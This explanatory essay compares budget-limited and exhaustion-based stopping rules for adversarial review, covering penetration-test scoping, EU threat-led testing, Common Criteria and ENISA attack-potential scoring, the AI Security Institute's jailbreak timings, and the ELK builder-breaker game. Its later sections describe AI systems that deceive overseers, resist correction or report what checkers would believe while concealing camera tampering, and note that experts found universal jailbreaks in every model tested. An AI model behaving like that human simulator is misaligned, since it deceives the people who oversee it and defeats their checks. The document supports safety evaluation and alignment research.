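# When to stop an adversarial review: budget-limited and exhaustion-based rules in security testing and AI alignment

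## The two stopping rules and the verdicts they allow

In an adversarial review, reviewers try to make a system or a proposal fail. Banks hire people to break into their websites, and AI companies pay people to coax harmful answers out of chatbots before release. The practice is also called "red teaming", a term that comes from military exercises. In computer security, it means simulating an attack on a system to expose its weaknesses, according to *AVISE* (2026), a paper on a framework for testing the security of AI systems. The term is used much more broadly in AI. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a range of practices so wide that the more automated kinds of red teaming are hard to distinguish from benchmarking, which means running a fixed set of test questions and counting the bad answers.

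Reviewers can also attack an idea that nobody has built yet. This happens in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers worry a great deal about systems that deceive the people in charge of them and resist correction. They want to know whether a training method could produce such a system before anyone uses the method on a powerful one, so one researcher describes the method on paper and others look for ways it could go wrong.

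Every adversarial review needs a stopping rule, which is a condition, fixed before or during the review, for ending the search for failures. Finding a flaw gives the reviewers a natural point to pause, but after a month without a break-in, they could always try for another month. A review gives a clean result if it ends with no unresolved failure, either because the reviewers found nothing or because the developers repaired what they found.

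Without a stopping rule, a review often ends when someone in authority wants it to. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team generative AI, one tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise the boss was already hinting that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. A win for the defenders would have been stronger evidence of the boss's wishes than of the software's security. Eleven of the interviewees described red teaming that began only after engineers had built the software, and four described red teaming just before public release, when a serious finding is most inconvenient.

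### Two ways to stop

A budget-limited rule ends the search when the reviewers run out of time, scope, money or compute. For example, a bank might hire two testers for two weeks to look for a way into customer accounts through its website. It gives them the site's addresses but no passwords, and forbids any attack that would take the site offline. On the second Friday, the testers stop and write up what they found.

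In a penetration test, assessors imitate real attacks to get around a system's security features. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places goals and rules in a planning phase before any testing. Another NIST definition, in Open Risk Manual's *Penetration Testing* entry, describes the assessors as "working under specific constraints". The limits are part of the method, and nobody expects the testers to continue until they run out of ideas.

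An exhaustion-based rule ends the search only when the reviewers cannot come up with another plausible failure story. A failure story explains how a proposal leads to a bad outcome and is consistent with what people know about the world.

Suppose someone proposes, on paper, a way to train an honest AI that watches a building through cameras. People ask it what is going on inside, and the developers reward every answer that human checkers judge to be true. A reviewer objects that the system might learn to give whatever answer the checkers would believe. While the checkers can see what is happening, an honest system and a system that predicts the checkers' beliefs give the same answers, so the training rewards both equally. If someone then tampers with a camera, the honest system reports the tampering, but the other reports that all is well because a checker looking at the screen would think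 so.

The reviewer has no evidence that any real system would learn the second habit, but this rule does not require any. The story is consistent with what people know about training, so the proposal fails and its author revises it. Reviewers then attack the revised version, and the cycle repeats until they cannot think of another such story. Some theorists hold proposals to this standard because they want methods that would work whatever turns out to be true about neural networks.

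The two examples also differ in the evidence they require. The bank's testers have to demonstrate a break-in, and a hunch that the login page looks weak merits at most a remark in their report. The reviewer of the paper proposal only has to tell a coherent story of how it could fail. The stopping rule and the standard of evidence can be chosen separately. A research group could give its critics two weeks to find a failure story, and a bank could keep paying testers until none of them had another attack to try.

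### What reviewers can conclude

If the testers get in, they have shown that the site was insecure, but failing to get in does not show that it is secure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can show a system to be secure, because security means avoiding bad outcomes from now on and nobody can observe the whole future. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, admits to having used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. The password may be good enough, or it may be that nobody has got round to guessing it, and the fifteen years without incident are consistent with either explanation.

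A clean result likewise shows only that the testers found nothing with the effort they spent. Outsiders can check that claim by reading the logs, counting the days, seeing which pages the testers tried, or hiring a second team with the same budget to see whether it also finds nothing. No finite search can establish that there is nothing to find, because that claim covers every attack anyone could make, including attacks nobody has invented. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) makes this distinction for AI products. Attackers can adapt across prompts, tools and long conversations, so a red team's results are evidence about the search it ran and cannot be an exhaustive account of what an attacker could get out of the product.

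The gap can be quantified when the search consists of repeated trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test of 520 prompts in which a model gives no harmful answer. If the model's true rate of harmful answers is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^520, which falls to 5% when *p* reaches about 0.57%, or one answer in 174. The testers may therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.57%, but not that it is zero, since a model that gives a harmful answer once in ten thousand prompts would pass the same test about 95% of the time. The bound also covers only prompts like those in the test. Without a further assumption about how test prompts resemble the ones users send, it puts no limit on the rate of harmful answers in use.

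An exhaustion-based rule doesn't close the gap, because reviewers stop when they run out of objections, and there may be flaws they haven't thought of. Two tired people who run out of objections in an afternoon satisfy the rule as fully as a research field that has tried for years. A pass under this rule therefore also reflects a certain amount of effort, but that amount is unstated.

| What the reviewers conclude | What it rests on | What would overturn it |
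|---|---|---|
| "Here is a failure" | A demonstration, or in a paper review a plausible story | The demonstration does not repeat, or the story contradicts something known |
| "We found nothing with this effort" | The record of a finite search | The record shows less effort, or effort of another kind |
| "We can think of no further failure story" | The reviewers' knowledge and imagination | One of them thinks of another |
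| "Nothing is there to be found" | No finite search is enough | A single failure, on any later day |

Mathematical proof is a partial exception to the last row. Cryptographers have proved the security of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a secret over an open line, but the proof assumes that a certain computation is too hard for any attacker to carry out. As Herley points out, every formal proof of security starts from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. A proof therefore replaces doubt about the search with doubt about the assumptions, which may be much smaller but cannot be removed by observation.

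When a review stops short of proof, an honest pass is an effort-bounded verdict, which states the kind and amount of effort the system or proposal withstood. For the bank it might read, "In March, two experienced testers working from outside for two weeks, without passwords and without attacks that could take the site offline, found no way into customer accounts." For the paper proposal it might give the number of reviewers, what they had broken before and how many months they spent. Palia and colleagues want decision-makers to state the test budget and the kind of adversary they have in mind, because the observed failure rate depends on the attacker's knowledge, capabilities, strategy and number of attempts. The date also matters because technology that was secure at installation can become insecure when someone publishes a new vulnerability, as the government of New South Wales warns in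 Digital NSW's *Test and verify security*.

A limit on effort constrains critics as much as defenders. Herley observes that a claim that something will happen, with no deadline, can be proven true but never false. "Somebody will break into this site" is such a claim. "This team will break into it within two weeks" is proven false if the team hasn't broken in by then.

### Assurance

People who commission a review usually want to know what they can rely on as a result. The technical term for this is assurance. One definition in NIST's glossary entry for *security assurance*, adapted from an international standard, is "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Assurance therefore requires a claim, which *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes as a statement about a system whose truth someone can evaluate, supported by arguments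 from objective evidence. "An outsider with two weeks and no password is unlikely to reach customer accounts" meets that standard better than "The site is secure."

The confidence also has to be justified, and a clean result alone is not enough. Engineers set out the reasoning in an assurance case, which NIST's *assurance case* entry defines as supporting a top-level claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. For the bank, the testers' clean result is the evidence. The argument has to establish that the testers were about as skilled as the likely attackers, that they tested the same site that customers use, and that the bank has not rebuilt it since. If any of these is false, the bank has little reason for confidence, even if the testers' work was flawless.

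Palia and colleagues use the term "illusion of evaluation" for the mistake of skipping this argument and treating a test result as enough support for claims that go beyond what the test measured. In one of their examples, an AI security assistant summarises its scans accurately but has never scanned some of the most critical machines, a gap that would not show up in a test of the summaries.

### Three uses of a review

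How much assurance a review must provide depends on how its results will be used. Often the purpose is to find flaws and fix them. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's page *CHECK penetration testing* compares a penetration test to a health check at the doctor's, which finds high blood pressure while there is still time to treat it. For this purpose, every flaw found is useful, and a review that finds none is, if anything, poor value for money. Palia and colleagues give the example of a model that provides usable help with building a chemical weapon, where one verified instance may be enough to restrict access, however rarely it occurs. Nobody has to estimate how many flaws remain in such cases, so stopping when the budget runs out does little harm, as long as nobody assumes that the review found them all.

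Research groups use reviews to choose which ideas to drop. A group with ten proposed training methods cannot build them all, and thinking of one way a method could fail usually takes far less work than finding out how it would behave in practice. If reviewers wrongly reject a method, the group loses a good idea, though perhaps only until someone shows that the argument against it was incoherent. If they wrongly accept one, the group wastes some effort before experiments expose the problem. It is therefore reasonable to reject a method just because a failure is plausible, though the group loses a lot if this rules out every idea that would have worked.

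A clean result matters in a deployment decision because people act on the absence of findings. Kaur notes that every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model and offers the results as evidence that the model is safe enough. Wrongly passing a system can harm many users, and wrongly rejecting one delays a useful product. A company cannot wait for its critics to run out of objections if they never will, and it cannot safely treat a two-week review that found nothing as proof that no problems exist. Palia and colleagues think a deployment decision may need tests of real outcomes in the particular product, controls built into its design, expert review, and monitoring with people ready to respond. They see no universal passing score that could replace these.

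Much confusion comes from reusing a result for a different purpose. A failure story can be reason enough to drop a research idea, but it does not measure how likely a finished system is to fail. A bug hunt that turned up little shows that a product is fit for release only if someone can argue that the hunt would probably have found the bugs that matter.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

The choice of rule has become part of a wider dispute about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone once it became more powerful than humans. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse them of holding a theory that fits any evidence after the fact and never makes clear predictions in advance. Applied to reviews, the charge is that critics of alignment proposals can always invent another failure,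 so no result could prove them wrong. If so, an exhaustion-based review can never end in a pass, which raises the question of whether critics would answer the charge by agreeing beforehand to a limit on their effort.

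## Stopping when the budget runs out: penetration tests, product certification and AI red-teaming

Security testers have worked under agreed limits on effort for decades, and they have had to decide what a client may conclude when testing stops at the limit. Penetration testers mostly limit their own time. Product certifiers also limit the strength of the attacker they consider, and people who test AI safeguards have begun to report how long it took to break them.

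### Scope, rules and price

Before a penetration test begins, the client and the testers agree in writing on its scope, the list of systems the testers may attack. They also agree on rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as "detailed guidelines and constraints established before the start of a security test". For the bank in the previous section, the rules would forbid attacks that take the website offline. They might also set the hours for testing and allow or forbid fake emails to staff.

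The law also limits the scope. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which is guidance by experienced testers, tells testers to check that the client owns every network address on the list, because one could belong to a hospital. A client also cannot give permission on behalf of the company that hosts its website. If the host refuses, its machines are out of scope, however useful they would be to an intruder.

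Within the scope, how hard the testers look depends on what they are paid. PTES gives the example of a customer who offers $100,000 for a test of one hundred internet addresses, or $1,000 each. That price can work across a hundred addresses, presumably because many of them need little attention. But if the customer wants a test of only one application, at a single address, that the whole business depends on, the same rate would give the testers $1,000 for far more than a hundredth of the work. PTES warns that a firm that accepts such terms has a motive to do a "less than complete job".

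PTES recommends estimating first how long the test will take. An experienced tester often knows roughly, and a less experienced one can check the logs of similar jobs. The firm then adds 20% for interruptions, such as a network outage at the client or meetings with managers about a serious finding, so a ten-day estimate becomes twelve days. If the extra days aren't needed, PTES considers it extremely unethical to bill the client for idle time. It suggests that the testers use those days for additional work for the client, such as trying again to exploit a weakness they had failed to exploit earlier.

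Every project also needs a definite end date, and any work after that date needs a new signed agreement. PTES's reasons for this are commercial. Clients often ask for more work, and a firm that keeps retesting for free may wait a long time to be paid. The end date therefore doesn't depend on what the testers are finding. They stop on that date and write their report whether they have found nothing for a week or have just found a promising lead, which a good report would mention.

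Scarfone and colleagues write that testing does not evaluate an organisation's security comprehensively and often has a narrow scope because time is short, whereas attackers can take as long as they need. Organisations also tend to avoid techniques that might disrupt their systems, but attackers do not have this constraint. A clean result therefore applies only to the systems listed, the techniques permitted and the days worked.

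Scarfone and colleagues also note that hands-on testing is worse than reading documents at finding some kinds of weakness, particularly in policies and configuration. An assessor who reads a firewall's rules may notice in an hour that it lets through traffic it should block, while an outside tester might never send that traffic. A bank with money for two weeks of work might learn more by spending a few of those days on reading. A report that gives only the total number of days doesn't show how they were split between reading and testing.

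The findings also depend on where the testers start. A test from the internet reveals little about what a dishonest employee could do, so some organisations commission a second test from inside the network. Scarfone and colleagues note that the outside test usually comes first, especially if the same people do both. If they did the inside test first, they would know things an outsider wouldn't, which would make the outside test less valid.

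### Twelve weeks for large financial firms

The EU now regulates the length of the test for some financial firms, rather than leaving it to the client and the testers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the terms for threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the particular groups that are likely to attack a firm. They attack the firm's live systems without its security staff knowing about the test. Systemically important banks, central securities depositories, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, among others, must undergo these tests unless the authority decides that a particular firm doesn't warrant one.

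The firm has six months from the authority's notice to submit a scope document, which its management body must approve. The document lists all the functions the firm considers critical or important and gives a reason for each one it leaves out of the test. An outside provider then studies who might attack the firm and how, which typically takes about four weeks. The firm chooses at least three attack scenarios, each with "flags", the objectives that the testers try to reach, such as the ability to change a payment instruction. An external testing team must normally have a manager with at least five years of experience and two more testers with at least two years each.

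The active phase of the test must last at least 12 weeks. The Commission bases this figure on experience with TIBER-EU, an earlier European framework for the same kind of test, and wants the testers to have time to go through every phase of an attack. Tests of large or complicated firms may take longer. The testers, the intelligence provider, the firm's control team and the authority's test managers must agree on when the phase ends. The head of the control team can suspend a test that endangers data or critical services, but only in exceptional circumstances.

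Twelve weeks is long for a penetration test but short for a patient intruder. The regulation deals with this through "leg-ups", help that the control team gives to testers who cannot get any further on their own. It expressly counts a shortage of time or resources as a reason for a leg-up. For example, if the testers spend five weeks trying to get into the network and fail, the control team might give them an ordinary employee's login, which a real attacker might have obtained by waiting. The testers can then spend the remaining seven weeks finding out what an intruder could do from there.

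If nobody recorded the leg-ups, readers might think the testers had got in unaided. If the testers had no leg-ups and never got past the outer defences, readers might make the opposite mistake and think the systems inside were secure, when nobody had learned anything about them. The testers' report must therefore list any leg-ups they received, the attack paths that worked, the paths that failed and the flags they did not reach.

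At the end, the authority gives the firm an attestation. It must include the dates of the test, the functions in scope, any of those functions that the testers did not test, and the length of the active phase in calendar days. It does not have to include whether the testers reached their flags. That information goes into a separate summary for the authority. The attestation is therefore evidence that the firm underwent a test of a certain length and scope, and a firm whose defences failed in the first week could receive one too. The firm must separately give the authority a plan for fixing what the testers found.

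The attestation is close to an effort-bounded verdict, but it measures effort only roughly, in calendar days, which do not show how many people worked on the test or for how many hours. Three testers splitting their time among several clients can take as many weeks as ten working on the test full-time.

### Certification by the attacker's effort

Someone who buys chips for bank cards would rather know how much work a criminal would need to do to break them than how many weeks testers spent on them. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, sets its limit by the attacker's effort. Before the evaluation, the developer declares how strong an attacker the product should resist, and a laboratory then examines whether it does.

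The measure of strength is attack potential. In the standard's evaluation manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), evaluators calculate it by adding up points for five factors:

- The time needed to find and carry out the attack scores nothing up to a day and 19 points beyond six months.
- Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team of experts in different fields.
- Knowledge of the product scores 0 if it is public and 11 if only a few individuals in the developer's organisation have it.
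- The window of opportunity reflects how long the attacker needs access to the product, or how many copies the attack uses up, and scores up to 10.
- Equipment scores 0 if it is readily available and up to 9 if the attack takes several kinds of specially made or very expensive equipment.

An attack's total score places it in a band. The developer claims one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and the product fails if the evaluators find a working attack whose score is too low for that level. Smartcards have their own scoring table, with different thresholds.

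| Level claimed | Attacker the product must resist | Points the easiest working attack must need, general table | The same for smartcards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | 10 | 16 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 14 | 21 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 20 | 25 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 25 | 31 |

Higher levels also demand a more thorough search. At AVA_VAN.2, the evaluators look for weaknesses without a set structure. At AVA_VAN.3, they concentrate on parts of the design that worried them earlier in the evaluation. At the top two levels, they must plan a method in advance and apply it to all the design evidence. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, they also search conference papers and university theses for relevant attacks.

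Evaluators can often score an attack without carrying it out. The Common Criteria manual works through the example of a login system that accepts pass numbers of four to six digits, with no digit repeated and no runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4. In the worst case, the user picks four digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 such numbers, and removing the 14 runs leaves 5,026. The system locks the terminal after too many wrong guesses, which limits an attacker to about 60 guesses an hour. On average, the attacker needs to try half of the numbers, or 2,513, which takes about 42 hours. A layman could therefore get in within days, with ordinary equipment and no inside knowledge. The manual gives this attack a score of 1, which is too low for the system to pass at any level.

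### Residual vulnerabilities

The claimed level also determines where the evaluators may stop. At AVA_VAN.3, they need not test for vulnerabilities that only an attacker with more than Enhanced-Basic attack potential could exploit. But they need some analysis to support leaving a vulnerability out, and sometimes they have to run a test to find out how hard the attack is.

If evaluators find a weakness that is too hard for the attackers in question to exploit, they record it as a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass. For example, a firewall with a flaw rated at 15 points for difficulty of exploitation passes at AVA_VAN.3, where the threshold is 14. The evaluators list the flaw in their report, with the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment needed to exploit it. The same firewall fails at AVA_VAN.4.

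This seems to me the most useful idea in the whole scheme for anyone who wants a critic to stop. ​

Evaluators can finish without running out of objections, because an objection counts against the product only if the attack requires few enough resources. The critic may still describe attacks that require more, and these are recorded but do not stop the product from passing.

However, the points cover only the attacks the laboratory thought of. A pass at AVA_VAN.3 reads like a statement about every attacker up to Enhanced-Basic, and that statement would be false if the laboratory had overlooked even one easy attack.

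### Three person-months on a smartcard

Smartcard laboratories in the EU follow *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which is in force, lists version 2 among the documents that apply to EU certification, so the notice in the February 2025 text that version 2 is not yet binding is out of date. Version 2 applies to certifications begun from 29 December 2025, and those already under way on that date could keep to the earlier version.

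ENISA gives guidance on the laboratory's effort as well as the attacker's. Testing a new chip from scratch at AVA_VAN.5 should take about three person-months after the laboratory has finished analysing possible vulnerabilities. Testing a product built on an already certified chip should take one to three person-months. A laboratory may depart from these figures if it explains why to the certification body, which issues the certificate. The figures are meant to make certificates comparable, so that a laboratory that tests for three months does not have to compete with one that tests for three weeks.

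Three person-months of work can support a claim about an attacker who spends a year, because evaluators estimate the length of an attack separately from the time they spend on it. Suppose a laboratory attacks a card with one of its defences switched off and measures how many readings of the chip's power consumption it needs to recover a key. If it understands how the defence multiplies that number, it can calculate that the attack on the real card would take six months, and score it accordingly.

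ENISA allows such extrapolation beyond four months only if the laboratory can justify it with analysis or measurements. It does not accept intuition or lucky successes as grounds. If the developer disputes a well-argued estimate, the laboratory has to do more tests. The time for these tests is added to the planned workload, so a dispute over one attack does not reduce the time for finding others.

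Some attacks would take so long that ENISA calls them "not practical", meaning the attacker could not finish in time to benefit. The time limit depends on what the card protects. An attack that takes a week is useless if the card holds only its owner's keys and the bank cancels them within days of a reported loss, but even an attack that takes a year may be useful if the card holds a key that the whole system shares. ENISA suggests three to five years as a cautious general figure, because a generation of cards lasts about that long, but prefers evaluators to decide case by case.

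An attack can also count as not practical because it destroys too many cards. For a production run of *n* cards, this happens once working out the attack needs *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²) cards or 2,000, whichever is lower. With 20,000 cards, the limit is 1,025. An attack that is not practical on even one factor receives the High rating, whatever its other scores.

### A worked example

ENISA scores an attack that extracts a secret key from a smartcard in two parts. Identification covers inventing the attack and showing that it works, and exploitation covers repeating it on another card. ENISA assumes that a different attacker carries out the exploitation by following the inventor's instructions. Smartcard users care about the distinction because those instructions may end up on the internet.

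The inventor is an expert who needs just under a month, fewer than ten cards, and some documents that the developer shares only under a confidentiality agreement. The inventor also needs "specialised" equipment, which usually costs between €10,000 and €200,000. With the instructions, a proficient person can repeat the attack in less than a day with equipment costing under €10,000. Then somebody develops a tool that also lets a proficient person do the inventor's part within a day.

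| Factor | Identification | Identification with the new tool | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 1 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 2 | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 |
| Cards needed | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 3 | Standard: 2 |
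| Subtotal | 13 | 8 | 7 |

Before the tool exists, the attack scores 13 + 7 = 20. On ENISA's scale, a total of 16 to 20 means that the card resists only attackers with Basic attack potential. The card could pass at AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, but it falls one point short of AVA_VAN.3 and 11 points short of the 31 needed for AVA_VAN.5. With the tool, the total drops to 8 + 7 = 15. Totals of 15 or less get no rating, so the unchanged card would now fail at every level.

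EU rules allow for this. If the threats to an unchanged product change, the certification body may have to reassess it. The European Commission says that a product that fails the reassessment should lose its certificate, though it may get a new one with a different scope. A certificate therefore reflects only the attack tools that the evaluators knew about when they last assessed the product.

The example also shows that one judgement can change the result. If the expert had needed five weeks instead of just under four, identification would have scored 5 for time instead of 3, raising the total to 22, and the card would have resisted Enhanced-Basic attackers. Developers therefore have an interest in the longer estimate. Under ENISA's procedure, they can challenge the laboratory's scores before certification, and the certification body decides if the two sides cannot agree.

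The scores are less exact than they look. The Common Criteria manual states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. It also warns that several vulnerabilities, each hard to exploit alone, may combine into an easier attack. A score can only be interpreted with its table, since 20 points is Basic for a smartcard but falls in the High band of the general table.

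### How long AI safeguards hold

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the models let through. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, tries to get past these safeguards and works with developers to improve them. Its testers look especially for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat the safeguards across a range of harmful requests.

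By December 2025, the AI Security Institute's expert testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Reporting only whether they succeeded would have hidden any progress, because every system would have had the same result. The institute also reported how long the testers needed. For requests related to biological misuse, the time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reported that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models.

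The institute found this improvement only for certain models and certain kinds of harmful request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* noted that protection still varied between companies.

These figures show how easily a review's verdict can depend on its budget. If two developers each hired experts for one hour, a model whose safeguards fall after ten minutes would fail the review, while one whose safeguards fall after about seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, would pass. With a budget of two days, both would fail. Someone told only "passed" and "failed" would think that the models differed in kind, but the two times would show that a determined expert could defeat either of them within a working day.

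Testers can measure the time to a break only if they succeed. If they run out of time first, they can report only that a break would take them longer than the time they had.

The Common Criteria tables were not designed for chatbots, but they help in judging a safeguard that takes several hours to defeat. In the general table, an attack that takes a day or less scores 0 for time. Suppose an expert (6 points) defeats a model's safeguards with public information, an ordinary computer and unlimited access to the model (0 points each). The attack scores 6 whether it took ten minutes or seven hours. A product open to a six-point attack fails at every level, so a safeguard that takes 40 times as long to defeat as before can still be in the lowest band by the standards of certified products.

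That comparison is harsh in one respect, because when people use a model over the internet, the developer can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. The Common Criteria manual includes the risk of detection under "window of opportunity". An attacker who needs seven hours of conspicuous attempts gives the developer far more chance to notice than one who needs ten minutes, so the extra hours may add a good deal of protection if the developer is monitoring use. They add less for a model that people can download and run on their own machines.

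ENISA's split between identification and exploitation applies here too, because the institute's figures measure how long an expert takes to find a jailbreak, not how long someone else would take to copy it. If the expert publishes the method, a layman may need only minutes. Two safeguards that each take an expert seven hours to break could differ greatly in how easily others can repeat the attack, for example if only one developer can block a published jailbreak the same day.

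Repairs complicate the accounting further. Suppose a developer gives a team of experts 40 hours to attack a new model. They break it after seven hours, the developer changes the filters, and the team finds nothing in the remaining 33. The version on sale has then faced only 33 hours of attack, from people who spent the first seven learning about a different version, so it would be wrong to announce that the model withstood 40. Certification has a stricter rule. The Commission's regulation lists fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a "major change", which should lead to re-evaluation.

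The amount of testing done in an expert hour also varies. A tester who knows how the filters work has an advantage over one who knows only what a customer would, and automated tools may do in minutes what used to take a person all day. Readers can therefore compare times to break only if they know the testers' experience, access and tools.

### How budget rules go wrong

Testers can spend a budget in the wrong place. PTES describes a client whose website runs on another company's machines. A test limited to the website will not find weaknesses in those machines, though an intruder could use them to break into the site. The testers may do everything the contract requires and still leave the easiest way in untested. Attackers are not bound by such limits, though clients have good reasons to set them, including the law and the fear of an outage.

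The EU's rules for financial firms make exclusions harder to hide, because the firm must justify each critical function it leaves out and the authority must approve the scope. Common Criteria evaluators also exclude some attacks. If a product will be kept in a locked room, for instance, they may disregard attacks that require opening its case, as long as they record the reason. The pass then doesn't cover a product that a customer puts in a public lobby.

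A low price can mean a shorter review without the result showing it. When a client compares three offers for "a penetration test of the web application", the cheapest may include two days of work instead of ten. All three firms could honestly report that they found nothing, and the firm that looked least is the most likely to do so. A client that wants a clean result for its customers may even prefer that firm. The EU's 12-week minimum limits this kind of competition. ENISA's guide of three person-months limits it less strictly, because a laboratory may spend less time if it explains why. Outside such schemes, a client can get some of the same protection by fixing the number of working days before asking for prices.

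The most common mistake may be to read "no findings" as "secure". For example, testers report that they found no way into customer accounts in two weeks, without passwords and without deceiving staff. Without anyone lying, a manager can shorten this to "penetration test passed" for a presentation, and a salesperson can then tell a customer that independent experts have confirmed that the site is secure. Buyers can misread certificates in the same way if they see that a product has passed but don't ask at which level, or whether the evaluators listed residual vulnerabilities.

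Testers can at least make a clean result harder to misquote by stating in one sentence of the report's summary how many days they tested, what was out of scope and what they found. A manager would then have to rewrite that sentence to leave out the limits.

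## Stopping when no failure story is left: worst-case alignment research

Penetration testers stop on a date in their contract. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has worked on AI alignment under an exhaustion-based rule, which sets no end date. He rejects a training method if he can tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. He also rejects methods that would cost far more than ordinary training, because developers would be tempted to use the cheaper, more dangerous alternative.

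*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents worst-case alignment research as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes how it could fail. One person can play both roles, as Christiano does in much of his work.

### The vault and the diamond

The main example is a fuller version of the camera story from the first section. The SmartVault is a building that guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The core of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

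People rate the video, but they care about the diamond. One sequence of actions might trap a thief. Another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake, or end with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If the videos look the same, they get the same rating.

The owner could install more cameras, which Christiano and colleagues consider sensible. But a capable enough system might get round those too, and the researchers don't want to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. They would rather ask the AI what happened. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, its calculations must somehow have taken the tampering into account, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering. Getting it to report such facts is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

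### One round of the game

The builder moves first and proposes a way to train a reporter, an extra part of the AI's network that can use the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. The builder would train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, so anyone who looks at the video and the list of actions can tell what happened. If the weak AI tampers with the camera, it does so clumsily. People write down the right answers, and training rewards the reporter for matching them.

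The builder hopes the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI does things nobody can understand. There is some reason to hope so, because the predictor already has to work out what is going on, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

The breaker replies with a test case, a description of one way the world could be. It needs only the details that affect the method, which here are how the predictor works and how people answer questions. Suppose the predictor and the people both use a Bayesian network, which is a map of possible facts, such as "the diamond is in the room" or "this wire carries a current". Arrows show which facts depend on which others, and anyone who knows some of the facts can use the map to calculate how likely the rest are. The predictor's map differs from the human one.

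Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are messier than this. They still allow the test case because it is logically consistent and physically possible. A method meant to work in every case has to work in this one, however unlikely it is.

Next, the builder says that the reporter should translate what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor might keep track of what is at each point in space. To translate, the reporter would find the points where the diamond is and check which of the three descriptions fits them. A reporter that works this way is a direct translator.

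The breaker then describes a bad behaviour that the same training could produce. The reporter could ignore most of what the predictor has worked out and use only the actions and the predicted video to calculate what a person who saw them would believe. Such a reporter is called a human simulator. The two reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
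|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily hangs a photo in front of the camera | Obviously a photo | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like those in the top three rows, because nobody could have labelled the bottom one correctly. Both reporters therefore get a perfect score, as in the camera story. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake.

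In the last move, the builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. The builder may ask for more details and look for a contradiction, or argue that training would produce the direct translator after all. If this argument works, the method survives and the breaker has to come up with a new test case. In this round the builder has no such argument, so the method fails and the builder has to propose another.

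### Later rounds

For the next attempt, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now gives a wrong answer in training, so the old counterexample no longer works.

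The breaker's new reporter imitates a better observer who checks for all one hundred flaws. The reporter gets every training question right. But if the SmartVault later attacked the camera through some property of transistors that no human knows about, the observer would miss the attack, and so would the reporter.

The builder then proposes AI assistants that help people learn whatever science they are missing. Christiano and colleagues grant that the assistants are honest and do their job, which is a generous assumption because training honest assistants is itself a hard problem. The breaker objects that training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less compute than training one that can also explain to people why they fold that way. With a limited compute budget, the predictor could still contain knowledge that people lack, and the reporter's answers could still conceal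 it.

Nobody has shown that such a gap in resources exists, but the burden of proof is on the builder, who could win this round with a good argument that people can learn anything a network can with similar resources. Whenever the builder asks whether people could learn a particular fact by doing a certain experiment, the breaker can answer "no", and Christiano and colleagues do not see how the builder would catch the breaker in a contradiction.

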